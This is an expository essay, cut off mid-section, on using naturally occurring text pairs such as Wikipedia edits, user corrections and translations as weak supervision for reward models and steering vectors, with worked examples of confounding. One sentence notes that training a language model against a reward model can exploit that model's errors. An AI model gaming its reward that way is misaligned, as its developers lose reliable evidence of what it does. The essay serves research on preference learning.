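# Naturally occurring text pairs as weak supervision for AI alignment

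## What a pair of texts can tell a learner

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people want, which requires evidence of what people want. Researchers often pay people to compare or correct a model's answers. Text that already exists in pairs is a cheaper source of evidence. Examples include an encyclopedia article before and after an edit, a machine's draft and the user's corrected version, a speech and its translation, and two answers to the same question with different numbers of votes. Such pairs serve as weak supervision, meaning training signals that are cheap and plentiful but noisy, indirect or incomplete.

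A Wikipedia article contained the sentence "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity," which an editor changed to "Lead programmers often spend their careers mired in obscurity." Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected this pair and some 180,000 others in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, all from edits where the editor had cited Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

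The edit changed several things at once. The subject lost its article and became plural, and the verb and "career" changed to match. "His" became "their", so the sentence no longer assumes that programmers are men. "Usually" became "often", which is slightly weaker. The sentence went from ten words to nine. Pryzant and colleagues classify the pair as demographic bias, and the editor very probably wanted to change the pronoun and seems to have made the subject plural to do so. The change to "often" has no obvious explanation. The editor also kept "mired in obscurity", which is hardly neutral.

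A *concept* is a property of a text that can vary, such as accuracy, politeness, length or language. Some concepts are *value-relevant*, meaning they bear on whether an AI system behaves as people want. The presumption about programmers' gender is value-relevant, but the grammatical number of the subject is not. The *concept shift* of a pair is the list of concepts that change between its two texts, with the size of each change. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) writes the shift as a vector with one entry per concept and a zero wherever the two texts agree. In the paper's example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame". Of the five concepts that describe each phrase, the judgement, colour and texture change, while the shape and object stay the same.

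A pair with only one non-zero entry is a *single-concept pair*. Natural edits seldom shift only one concept. The average pair in the Wikipedia corpus changes about four words in a sentence of 28, and fewer than a third of the pairs change exactly one word. Even a one-word change can shift more than one concept. An editor who replaces "revealing" with "alleging", for example, removes the article's endorsement of a claim and arguably adds suspicion. The number of concepts a pair shifts depends partly on how finely one distinguishes them.

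### Natural, elicited and synthetic pairs

The programmer sentences form a *natural pair*, two related texts that exist because someone was doing their own work, in this case improving an article, and not because a researcher asked for them. In an *elicited pair*, people compared or edited the texts because someone asked or paid them to. The summarisation dataset Learn to Summarize consists of elicited pairs, in which trained workers ranked two summaries of the same article. In a *synthetic pair*, a model generated or rewrote at least one of the texts to make the pair.

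A text pair is naturally occurring if nobody produced it for the sake of a comparison, even if a machine wrote one of the texts. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an email, fixes the draft and sends it. The draft and the sent email are a natural pair. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) is about learning from edits of this kind. Other cases are harder to classify. Joshi and colleagues point out that pairs can be made easily by setting sentences from Wikipedia articles side by side, but in that case a researcher has paired the natural sentences. The distinction matters because much of the published evidence for the methods comes from elicited or synthetic pairs, whose makers had some control over how the texts differed.

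### What drops out of the comparison

To learn what makes an argument well put from scores for thousands of unrelated arguments, a learner has to separate the quality of the writing from the topic, the stance and whatever the judges already believed. *Learning From Revisions* (Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth, 2021) avoids much of this problem by comparing versions of the same claim, taken from Kialo, a debating site where users suggest revisions and moderators accept or reject them. Both versions argue the same point, so neither the topic nor the stance can explain why one is better. When writers revise their own drafts, differences between authors can't explain it either.

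Nobody has to annotate these pairs, either. Skitalinskaya and colleagues took 210,222 pairs of consecutive versions from Kialo, and reached 377,659 by also pairing versions further apart. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) drew 5.8 million training pairs from the votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and used natural pairs to prepare models for smaller sets of human judgements.

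The cancellation also means that the pairs hold no information about a property that never differs within a pair. A million edits that leave the topic alone cannot show which topics people would rather read about, and if both texts are always polite, a learner cannot tell from them whether people prefer politeness.

### What nobody wrote down

The largest gap in what a pair of texts shows is the reason for the change. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on revision, separates the edit action (insert, delete, merge, split) from the edit intention, which is the editor's goal. A simple scheme common in this research first divides edits by whether they preserve meaning. Surface edits, such as corrections of grammar and formatting, preserve it. Edits that change meaning include adding information, correcting a fact, supplying a citation and simplifying.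 One saved revision can contain several edits with different intentions. Software that compares two versions can recover most of the actions, but identifying the intentions requires a comment from the editor, an annotator's judgment or a guess.

Comments help where they exist. Pryzant and colleagues could build their corpus only because editors had given neutrality as their reason, and even then they judged 5.6% of a hand-labelled sample of 500 pairs to be noise. On Kialo, 74% of the consecutive pairs have a recorded revision type, but the types are coarse. The corpus labels a change from "African American soldiers" to "Black soldiers" as a typo or grammar correction, the same label it gives to changing "insure" to "ensure". A learner that relied on this label would treat a choice about how to name a group of people as a spelling correction.

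Sometimes it is not clear which text in a pair is better. In the Kialo study, two of the researchers checked 315 pairs and agreed that the later version was better in 93% of them, no different in 3% and worse in 2%. They disagreed on the rest. This is encouraging, but moderators had already approved the edits, and the researchers were testing their own hypothesis. The figure is unlikely to be the same for a site that anyone can edit.

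Skitalinskaya and Wachsmuth (2023), in *To Revise or Not to Revise*, describe several problems with learning from revisions. Users make accidental mistakes, users and moderators have biases, and people with conflicting opinions disagree about what needs editing. To exclude edit wars, they removed every revision history in which someone had reverted a claim. Unrevised text may be good or merely overlooked. A revision may also fix one flaw and leave others, as with the obscure programmers.

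*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* uses only those edits from Wikipedia's history that revert suspected vandalism, and labels the restored text as the better one. This makes the order of each pair fairly reliable, but it narrows what a learner can take from the pairs, because the difference between an article and a vandalised copy is very unlike the difference between a good paragraph and a slightly better one.

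A text before and after revision, or two texts with different numbers of votes, form an *ordered pair*. The order is evidence, though shaky, of which text people preferred. Translations and paraphrases are *unordered*. A translation has a source and a target, but the French text of a parliamentary speech is not an improvement on the English. Chen (2022), in *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation*, counts parallel texts among the structures that arise in people's daily lives, with parliamentary records, film subtitles and transcripts of talks as sources.

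Unordered pairs are mainly useful for learning what the two texts share. *A Multi-Task Approach for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representations* (2019) assumes that two paraphrases have the same meaning and differ only in syntax. The method gives each sentence one representation for meaning and another for syntax, then trains the model to rebuild the first sentence from its own syntax and the second sentence's meaning. This can only work well if the meaning representation holds what the two sentences share. No one has to judge which sentence is better.

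### Two uses: a score and a direction

With ordered pairs one can fit a *reward model*, a model that gives a text a score meant to track how much people would prefer it. The usual link between scores and choices is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of preferring one text is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the following loss small, on average over all pairs:

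loss = log(1 + exp(r_worse − r_better))

Here r_better is the score of the text that people preferred, r_worse is the score of the other text, exp is the exponential function and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the choice people made. When the scores are equal, that probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If the better text leads by two points, the loss falls to about 0.13, and if it trails by two points, the loss rises to about 2.13. The pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore have the most influence on training. In an early use of the Bradley-Terry model on natural revisions, Skitalinskaya and colleagues ranked all the versions of a claim by quality.

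Only the difference between the scores enters the loss, so anything that contributes equally to both scores cancels, as noted earlier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind preference training, covers the case where the score is a weighted sum of features of the text. Fitting the reward model is then logistic regression on the differences between the two texts' features. If a feature always has the same value in both texts, its difference is zero and no amount of data can determine its weight. Any feature that differs can receive weight, including one the editor never thought about. Wrong weights matter more here than in an ordinary classifier, because developers then train a language model to produce text that scores highly, and that training can exploit the reward model's errors.

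The other use looks inside a language model. At each layer, the model represents a text as a long vector of numbers, its *activation*. A *concept direction* is a direction in that space along which researchers think a concept varies. In the simplest method, it is the average difference between the activations of the two sides:

v = (1/N) · Σ [a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)]

N is the number of pairs, and Σ sums the bracket over all of them. In each pair, x⁺ is the text with more of the concept and x⁻ the text with less, and a(·) is the activation at a chosen layer and position in the text. The result, v, is the concept direction. It is called a *steering vector* when someone adds it to a model's activations to change what the model writes. The method works even if neither text is better, as long as one knows which has more of the concept, so translations can supply a direction for language.

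Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used this average to strengthen or weaken seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including sycophancy and refusal. They made their pairs for the purpose. The two texts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end. They reasoned that holding everything else constant cancels "other confounding variables". GPT-4 wrote the questions for two of the behaviours. There are other methods, such as taking the main axis of variation among the differences, but *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still uses the plain average as the simpler and well-supported choice.

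A natural pair has no such control. The activation difference for the programmer sentences would add together the dropped presumption about gender, the plural, the weaker adverb and the missing word. Averaging over many pairs removes changes that go one way as often as the other, but not changes that tend to occur with the one of interest, and editors who remove "his" may often switch to the plural. Such pairs are *confounded*, and they mislead a reward model for the same reason. In the extreme case, which Joshi and colleagues analyze, two concepts always change together and a learner cannot separate them using the pairs alone.

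### Where the idea comes from

The general argument predates its use in alignment. Roth (2017), in *Incidental Supervision*, argued that there would never be enough annotated data for every task, and that learning should draw on incidental signals, which are weak signals that exist in the data and the environment independently of the task. One example is learning to write names in another alphabet. English and Russian news mention "Hussein" more often in the same weeks, so words whose frequencies rise and fall together may be the same name. "Iraq" rises in those weeks too, so a second signal is needed, such as similarity of sound. Roth distinguished this from *distant supervision*, where a rule of thumb labels a whole training set automatically. Treating every later version of a text as the better one is distant supervision by this definition, and Skitalinskaya and colleagues call it that,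 although the edits themselves are incidental signals.

Yin, Neubig and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Represent Edits*, treated archived edits as a data source in their own right. One network compressed an edit into a vector, and a second rebuilt the new version from that vector and the old version. They wanted to group similar edits and apply them elsewhere, and did not ask which version was better. In tests on program code, simple and distinctive edits formed tight clusters. But two unrelated kinds of clean-up also clustered together, apparently because both delete names in parentheses. The vectors depended heavily on surface features, and models trained on natural pairs for alignment may do the same.

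A similar source of supervision is the feedback people give chatbots during a conversation without being asked. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports extracting more than 170,000 samples of this feedback from chats and training models on them. Such feedback responds to only one text, whereas a pair gives the learner two to compare.

The main kinds of pair differ in what they hold constant and in how far one can trust their order:

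| Pair | What usually stays the same | What usually changes | Does the order show which side is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document before and after an edit | Topic, most of the wording | Grammar, tone, facts, citations, length | Often; more safely when the edit reverts vandalism |
| Code before and after a change | Project, most of the code | Bugs, features, style | Often, but a new feature is not a correction |
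| Machine draft and its user's correction | Task, much of the content | Errors, tone, fit to the user's needs | Usually, for that user |
| Two answers with different votes | Question | Author, content, length, style | It shows which one voters favoured |
| Text and translation | Most of the meaning | Language, idiom | No |
| Two paraphrases | Most of the meaning | Syntax, word choice | No |
| Elicited comparison | Prompt or source text | Anything else the two texts do differently | Yes, in the judges' opinion |
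| Synthetic contrast | Whatever its maker held constant | The intended concept, and any side effects | Only if its maker built in a better side |

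## How several changes at once mislead a learner: a worked example

Suppose someone collects machine drafts and their corrected versions, hoping to learn from them what accuracy is. The corrected versions also tend to be longer, because a true statement may need a date or a qualification that the false one lacked. Length is then a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts which text people preferred but is not the reason they preferred it. A toy example with only these two concepts and made-up numbers makes the size of the error easy to see because, unlike with real pairs, we know the right answer.

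### The average difference

Suppose also that raising a text's accuracy by 1 moves the model's activation one unit along an accuracy direction, that raising its length by 1 moves it one unit along a length direction, and that the two directions are perpendicular. Each activation difference then consists of two numbers, with accuracy first. Every correction raises accuracy by 1. In 80% of the pairs it also raises length by 1, which gives (1, 1), and in the other 20% the length stays the same, which gives (1, 0). The average difference is

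v = 0.8 · (1, 1) + 0.2 · (1, 0) = (1, 0.8)

The cosine of the angle between v and the accuracy direction is 1 when the two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. Here it is 1/√(1² + 0.8²), or about 0.78, which corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees. Adding v to a model's activations to make its answers more accurate also makes them longer, by 0.8 units for every unit of accuracy.

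More pairs of the same kind make the estimate of v's length component more precise, but it still converges to 0.8, which is the wrong value. The estimate typically differs from 0.8 by about 0.04 in a random sample of 100 such pairs, and by about 0.004 in a sample of 10,000.

Under these assumptions, the average difference is the sum of the concept directions, each multiplied by that concept's average shift. A concept therefore contaminates v whenever its average shift isn't zero. If the other 20% of corrections shortened the text by 1, the average would be (1, 0.6), and its cosine with accuracy would be 0.86. The size of the shifts matters too. If the other 20% left length unchanged but the lengthening corrections added 3 units instead of 1, v would be (1, 2.4), whose cosine is 0.38 with accuracy and 0.92 with length. It would essentially be a length direction, even though every pair raised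 accuracy.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When a calculation leaves out a variable, that variable's effect ends up in the estimates for the others. Here the missing variable is a concept, so the problem could be called *omitted-concept bias*. It comes more from the calculation than from the pairs. Someone who measured length could average only the 20% of pairs in which it did not change and get (1, 0), which is exactly the accuracy direction. But they would have to think of length first, and length is unusually easy to measure. Fewer people would think to check whether the corrections also sound more confident.

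Image models show the same effect. In a collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties occur together almost only in pictures of men. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that Erogullari and colleagues obtained nearly identical directions for the two concepts, and that steering an image generator towards "necktie" also produced facial hair such as moustaches. For language models, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length among the things a difference of averages can pick up, and adds that some imbalance can remain even after researchers balance the data.

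### The reward model

A reward model built on the same two concepts scores a text as w_A times its accuracy plus w_L times its length. We assume for now that length rises by 1 in every pair, not just in 80% of them. The corrected text then always scores w_A + w_L higher, and under the Bradley-Terry model the chance that people prefer it is the logistic function of that sum. If people prefer it 88% of the time, any two weights that add up to 2 fit equally well.

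| Weights (accuracy, length) | Chance of preferring the corrected text in the training pairs | Chance of preferring a text that is more accurate but shorter |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |

The last column shows a kind of pair that never occurs in training, in which one text is more accurate by 1 and shorter by 1, so its lead is w_A − w_L. The model with weights (2, 0) scores the more accurate text higher, while the model with weights (0, 2) scores the longer, less accurate one higher. Both models have the same training loss, and they would also perform equally well on held-out pairs from the same source, because length and accuracy rise together there too.

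Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how to infer from a user's choices how the user trades off several qualities. In *The Missing Coefficients*, they give the general rule that two sets of weights predict the same choices whenever the difference between them is perpendicular to every feature difference in the data. The difference between (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (2, −2), which is perpendicular to (1, 1). The comparisons carry no direct information about such a direction, and collecting more of them may not add any. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, turn this into a test that depends only on which texts are compared, so researchers can run it before anyone makes a choice. The weights are *identifiable*, meaning recoverable from enough data, exactly when the feature differences vary in every direction. In the example, they have no component along (1,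 −1).

In practice the fit still returns a single answer, because developers usually add a penalty on the squared weights. Any two weights that add up to 2 can be written as 1 + t and 1 − t. Their squares add up to 2 + 2t², which is smallest when t is 0. The penalty therefore selects (1, 1), whose squares add up to 2, over (2, 0) and (0, 2), whose squares add up to 4.

This even split comes from the penalty, not from anything people chose. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights would be 2 for all three candidates, so it would not favor any of them. The split also depends on the units. Suppose length is measured in units a tenth as large, so that every correction adds 10 of them. The weights that fit with the smallest sum of squares are then about 0.02 for accuracy and 0.2 for length. Nearly all of the lead now comes from length, and the chance of preferring the shorter, more accurate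 text drops from 50% to 12%. In a neural reward model nobody chooses the units, and the credit a concept receives may depend on how strongly the network happens to represent it.

Someone who treats every revision as better than the version it replaced has data in which the corrected text wins 100% of the time, not 88%. No finite weights fit such data best, because the loss keeps falling as the sum of the weights grows. Li and Xu note that in this situation the strength of the penalty mainly sets the size of the weights. In the example, adding 0.06 times the sum of the squared weights to the average loss gives weights that total about 2. With 0.001 in place of 0.06, the same pairs give a total of about 5.2.

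### What more data can and cannot fix

The weights are impossible to recover here because accuracy and length always change together. In the original pairs, 20% of the corrections left length unchanged. If the true weights are (2, 0), people prefer the corrected text in 88% of those pairs too. The figure is 73% if the weights are (1, 1) and 50% if they are (0, 2). A logistic regression that includes both accuracy and length can therefore recover the weights from the original pairs, even though the plain average of those pairs was misleading, provided that the labels record real choices.

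How much data a learner needs to separate accuracy from length depends on how often one changes without the other. With true weights of (2, 0), the typical error in the accuracy weight is about 3.1 divided by the square root of the number of pairs in which length stayed the same. The other pairs do not reduce it. If 2,000 of 10,000 pairs leave length unchanged, the error is 0.07. If only 100 do, it is 0.31, and if only ten do, it is roughly 1, which makes it hard to tell (2, 0) from (1, 1).

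Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make the same distinction. No amount of data can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features, but a large amount can when the correlation is strong but imperfect. One of their examples is completeness and conciseness, since few answers manage both. They consider perfect correlation unrealistic, which is probably true of any two concepts that people bother to distinguish. But in a dataset of realistic size, a near-perfect correlation can be as bad as a perfect one. In their experiment, reward models got 64.5% of correlation-breaking pairs right when truthfulness and instruction-following were uncorrelated in training, and 57.8% when the correlation was 0.9.

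Including both concepts in the regression is not always enough either. A single weight for length gives extra length the same value in every task, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the ideal degree of conciseness differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing. The type of task affects which text in a pair is better, so it does not cancel out even though it is the same for both.

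Random label errors are a milder problem. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random turns an 88% preference into a 69% preference and shrinks the fitted lead from 2 to 0.8, but the corrected text keeps the lead, and the flips do not shift credit from accuracy to length. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise reports that reward models were fairly robust to swapping the preferred and rejected answers in part of the data. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% of its labels corrupted scored 0.804 and 0.655 on two standard tests, close to the results with clean labels. With entirely random labels, the scores were 0.532 and 0.452, about what guessing would give.

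Even lopsided mistakes can be harmless. Suppose judges favour whichever text they read first, so that they err 10% of the time when the first text is better and 30% of the time when the second is. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that, if the two cases are equally common, training on these labels is equivalent to training on labels of which 20% were flipped at random. Mistakes do more harm when they depend on features of the texts themselves. If hurried judges overlook the better text mainly when it is shorter, their mistakes push the weight on length upwards, and more labels from the same judges will not correct it.

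### When mixed pairs are enough

The regression worked because someone knew that the concepts were accuracy and length and could measure both. For natural pairs, nobody has a complete list of concepts. Under some conditions, including the right mixture of pairs, a learner can still separate the concepts without a list, even if no pair changes only one concept.

The idea comes from work on images. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) is about pairs of pictures that share some underlying factors and differ in others, such as two pictures of a robot arm in which one joint and the background colour have changed. Earlier work had shown that unpaired images cannot reveal the factors without further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues proved that pairs can reveal them, even if nobody records which factors changed. Their theorem requires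 that, for every factor, it is possible to draw two pairs in which only that factor stays fixed in both. It also assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that the image depends on them smoothly and reversibly, and that every pair changes the same known number of factors. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may not meet these assumptions, but when they trained more than 15,000 models, pairs without annotations were enough to learn separated factors reliably on several benchmarks.

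Joshi and colleagues carry the idea over to language models, in the linear case, where each concept has a fixed direction in activation space. Their condition, and most of the proof, come from a 2023 paper by Sébastien Lachapelle, who is also one of their number, and others. For each concept k, one takes all the pairs in which k stays fixed. Between them, those pairs must change every other concept. In symbols, if V is the set of concepts that ever change and S is the set that a particular kind of pair changes, then

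⋃ {S : k ∉ S} = V \ {k}, for every k in V

This is more lenient than the 2020 requirement because any number of pairs may now help to isolate a concept. Suppose there are four concepts and each pair changes exactly one. These data are nearly ideal and satisfy the newer condition, but they fail the older one because any two pairs leave at least two of the same concepts fixed.

Suppose the example also includes tone, and a third of the pairs change accuracy and length, a third change accuracy and tone, and a third change length and tone. The pairs that leave accuracy fixed change both length and tone, and the same check works for the other two concepts. The condition therefore holds, even though no pair changes only one concept. Now suppose instead that some pairs change accuracy and length together and the rest change only tone. The pairs that leave accuracy fixed then never change length,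 so the condition fails, and adding more pairs of the same two kinds would not fix it.

The reason has to do with sparsity. The learner looks for the description of the pairs in which the fewest concepts change. Suppose that it mistakes a blend, accuracy plus length, for a concept and uses it in place of accuracy. The number of changes per pair is then as follows:

| What really changes | Changes counted with accuracy, length, tone | Changes counted with the blend, length, tone |
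|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and length | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy and tone | 2 | 2 |
| Length and tone | 2 | 3 |
| Tone only | 1 | 1 |

Whenever length changes, the blend changes too. With the three kinds of two-concept pair, the blend raises the average count from 2 to 2.33, so a learner that minimises the count will reject it. If the data contain only accuracy-and-length pairs and tone-only pairs, the blend does not raise the count, and the learner has no reason to prefer the true concepts. It still separates tone from the other two, because the pairs that leave tone fixed change both accuracy and length. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, analyse such cases of partial separation in a related setting and describe exactly which factors remain entangled.

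The original corrections also fail the condition, because every one of them changes accuracy. Meeting it would require adding edits that change length but not accuracy, such as cuts to fit a word limit.

### What the condition takes for granted

Besides a good mixture of pairs, the proof assumes that activations encode concepts linearly, so that a given gain in accuracy moves the activation by the same amount in the same direction whatever the text is about. Joshi and colleagues cite a good deal of evidence for this, but it remains a hypothesis. The proof also assumes that no concept's direction is a combination of the others, so there cannot be more varying concepts than the activation has dimensions, typically around a thousand. A large and varied collection of edits might well vary more concepts than that.

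The shifts must also vary in size. Suppose that every accuracy-and-length pair raises both by exactly 1, so that accuracy minus length stays constant. A learner that uses this difference in place of accuracy counts one change in those pairs instead of two, which offsets the extra change it counts in the length-and-tone pairs. The false description then ties with the true one at an average of two changes per pair. To rule this out, Joshi and colleagues assume that the sizes of the shifts vary continuously, an assumption they say fails when the possible shifts form a small fixed set. This may be the assumption that fails most often in text, since many concepts are nearly on-or-off, such as the language of a sentence or whether a claim has a citation. The method can still work when the assumption fails, because the assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and it did well in tests on switches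 from English to French.

Finally, the changes must be sparse. In principle, it is enough for each pair to leave one of the varying concepts fixed. A pair in which everything changes, such as two unrelated texts, does not count towards the condition for any concept. Without a preference for sparse descriptions, the other assumptions guarantee only that the learned directions together span the right space, and each direction may still change every concept. The learner also needs a limit on the average number of changes per pair. The proof sets this limit at the true average, which nobody knows for natural pairs, and it gives no figure for how many pairs are enough.

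If all of this holds, the learner has one direction for each concept, but the order and scale of the directions are arbitrary. No direction is labelled as tone, and because the scale can be negative, the direction for accuracy may point towards less accuracy. Joshi and colleagues suggest adding each direction to the activations in turn and reading what the model writes. The output can suggest a name for the direction, but it is weak evidence that the direction contains only one concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, from tests of five traits in two models, that many different vectors had the same effect on behaviour. Those tests did not cover vectors learned with a sparsity constraint, which might fare better.

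The directions also do not show which way is good. Finding that out requires ordered pairs, which can be used to fit a weight for each recovered concept. The sign of each weight shows what people chose, which may differ from what they value. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choices alone cannot separate how much people value something from how much attention they give it and what they pick by default, and that neither a larger reward model nor more choices of the same kind would help. If long answers get the most votes, readers may like the length, or they may never have noticed the short ones.

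## Choosing a source: revisions of documents and code

Pairs are most useful when each one changes few concepts, different pairs change different concepts, and there is some record of why the change was made. Revision histories can come fairly close to this, but much depends on how they are split into pairs.

### Cutting pairs from Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes the full history of its articles, so anyone can compare two successive versions. But a single saved revision may correct a date, add a paragraph and remove an insult, and a pair of whole articles would mix these changes together. *Text Editing by Command* (Faltings, Galley and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the history into single-sentence edits. Its dataset, WikiDocEdits, contains 11,850,786 edits from the English Wikipedia.

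They began by discarding revisions that touched more than one section of an article, revisions without an editor's comment, and certain kinds of page, such as talk pages. They then stripped out the markup and split both versions into sentences. A program matched the sentences that the two versions shared and treated the rest as possible edits. It paired a leftover old sentence with a leftover new one if their BLEU score, a measure of overlapping word sequences from translation research, met a low threshold of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unpaired old sentences counted as deletions, and unpaired new ones as insertions. Finally, they kept only revisions with exactly one edit.

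The last rule limits each revision to one edit because an editor writes a single comment for the whole revision, and if there were several edits, it would be unclear which one the comment was about. The rule also skews the sample. It excludes revisions that rework a whole section, and it seems to exclude those that replace a sentence with completely new wording, because the program would count that as a deletion plus an insertion.

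Half of the remaining edits insert or delete three words or fewer, in sentences with a median length of 23 words. The comments have a median length of only three words, but they help a model reproduce the edits. Faltings and colleagues trained a model to carry out an edit when given the old sentence, its context, some web search results and the comment. It reproduced the editor's new sentence exactly in 30% of cases, and in 20% when they withheld the comment.

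Some editors' comments are misleading, though. One editor wrote "Reword" about a change to a sentence on TikTok's mode for children. The edit cut a mention of the company having removed some accounts and added that the mode blocks direct messages and comments. A learner that relied on the editor's comment would misclassify this change of facts as a change of style. Another editor, with the comment "corrected tense for decedent", changed "has not been an active producer since 1992" to "was not an active producer since 1992". The new version no longer implies that the man is alive, but its grammar is worse.

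### How reliable are edit intentions?

If the comment is not enough, one can label the intention behind each edit by hand or with a classifier. Lan and colleagues compare two dozen labeling schemes. Some schemes list categories without definitions or examples, and some categories, such as "copy-editing", are very broad. The schemes also differ in how finely they divide intentions, which makes it hard to compare labels across datasets.

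Researchers who label by hand usually train annotators with guidelines and practice rounds, then measure how well they agree, often with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. The survey gives no typical values, so it does not show how reliable hand labels generally are, but it treats them as the standard for judging automatic ones. Hand labels are also expensive. The hand-labelled Wikipedia corpus that Diyi Yang and colleagues published in 2017 has about 5,700 sentence pairs, roughly one for every 2,000 edits in WikiDocEdits.

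Classifiers can label millions of edits, but Lan and colleagues warn that classifiers are sensitive to changes of domain and to the guidelines used to label their training data. Older classifiers, which rely on hand-designed features, also handle paraphrase poorly. Large language models capture an edit's meaning better, but their output is less consistent and harder to reproduce.

Ordinary comparison software can also introduce mistakes before anyone assigns a label. If an author changes "went on to conduct" to "performed", the software may report the deletion of a four-word phrase, when the author deleted "went on to" and replaced "conduct" with "performed". An annotator who sees only the deletion may conclude that the author removed content.

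Faltings and colleagues applied the classifier from Yang's group to a 1% sample of WikiDocEdits. The table compares the result with the hand labels in the 2017 corpus. An edit can have several labels, so the columns may not add up to 100%.

| Intention | WikiDocEdits, labelled by a classifier | 2017 corpus, labelled by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-editing | 29.2% | 11.8% |
| Wikification (links and house style) | 21.1% | 33.1% |
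| Adding content | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| References and verifiability | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| Clarification | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Simplification | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Updating facts | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Vandalism | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Removing vandalism | 0.05% | 1.9% |
| Neutral point of view | 0% | 0.3% |
| No label | 21.4% | 1.2% |

Some of these differences probably reflect the filters, since restoring a vandalised article, for example, often changes more than one sentence. But the classifier gave no label to a fifth of the edits, which suggests that it was poorly suited to many of them. It also found no neutrality edits, which is suspicious because, at the rate in the hand-labelled corpus, the sample of 118,818 edits should contain about 350. Pryzant and colleagues found some 180,000 neutrality pairs in Wikipedia's history by reading the editors' comments. Someone using this classifier to search WikiDocEdits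 for neutrality edits would probably conclude, wrongly, that there were none.

The comments seem to be a better place to start than a general classifier when looking for edits made with a rare intention. A classifier is more useful for sorting common edits, but even then it would be wise to check a few hundred of its labels by hand.

### Edits for neutrality

Neutrality is one of the few value-relevant concepts for which Wikipedia has many pairs with a stated reason. Most of Pryzant and colleagues' corpus concerns framing, meaning wording that favors one side, such as "best", or "pilfered from" in place of "based on". Other pairs concern what they call epistemological bias, where wording such as "revealing" subtly affects how believable a claim seems. The smallest changes can be the demographic ones, which remove a presumption about a group of people.

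To exclude other kinds of edit, they dropped edits that fixed spelling or grammar or added references or links, which should weaken some of the confounding. They also dropped edits that changed fewer than four characters, presumably because most of those are typos. But changing "his" to "their" takes three single-character operations, and changing "he" to "they" takes two, so a sentence in which the editor changed only the pronoun would not be in the corpus. The sentence about lead programmers is there because its editor changed other things as well. For this concept, the filter therefore removes the pairs that come closest to changing only one concept and keeps the confounded ones.

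Edits that make a sentence more neutral can also change its other properties. Many editors neutralise a sentence by deleting the loaded word, which also shortens it. If shortening is more common than lengthening, the average difference between the two sides will partly be a direction for brevity. Similarly, if editors remove praise more often than criticism, a learner may treat less favourable sentences as more neutral. Both effects are fairly easy to check for by counting words and running a sentiment classifier on both sides.

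Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires an encyclopedic tone and due weight for each view. That is sensible for an encyclopedia, but a user who asks an AI system for a wedding speech or a frank opinion of a manuscript wants something else. The pairs show how Wikipedia's editors revise text when they invoke the policy, but they can't teach a model where the policy should apply, because they all come from Wikipedia, where it does.

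Sentence pairs also capture only part of the policy. Whether an article gives a view due weight depends on how much space the other views get, and no single sentence can show that. *It's All Relative* (2023) instead uses whole articles from before and after such edits to score bias. However, two versions of an article can differ in many more ways than two versions of a sentence.

Even within the norm, there is often more than one good rewrite. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) notes that Pryzant and colleagues' model matched the editor's rewrite on 46% of edits where the bias lay in a single word. Some of the other 54% were surely bad rewrites, but some may have been acceptable alternatives. Training that treats the editor's version as the only right answer will penalise those alternatives. The pair is evidence only that the editor preferred the new sentence to the old one.

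### News and academic writing

News articles also change after publication. NewsEdits, one of the largest revision datasets in the survey by Lan and colleagues, has 40 million sentence pairs, with automatic labels for what changed but not why. The missing reasons probably matter more here than on Wikipedia, because news articles are often revised to report new events. If a report first gives a death toll of 12 and later one of 30, both figures may have been the best available at the time. A learner that treats the later version as more accurate can't learn anything about accuracy from such a pair, because no feature of the text makes 30 more accurate than 12.

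Intention labels made for Wikipedia only partly fit news. According to the survey, researchers studying headline changes replaced the categories that did not fit and added ones specific to journalism.

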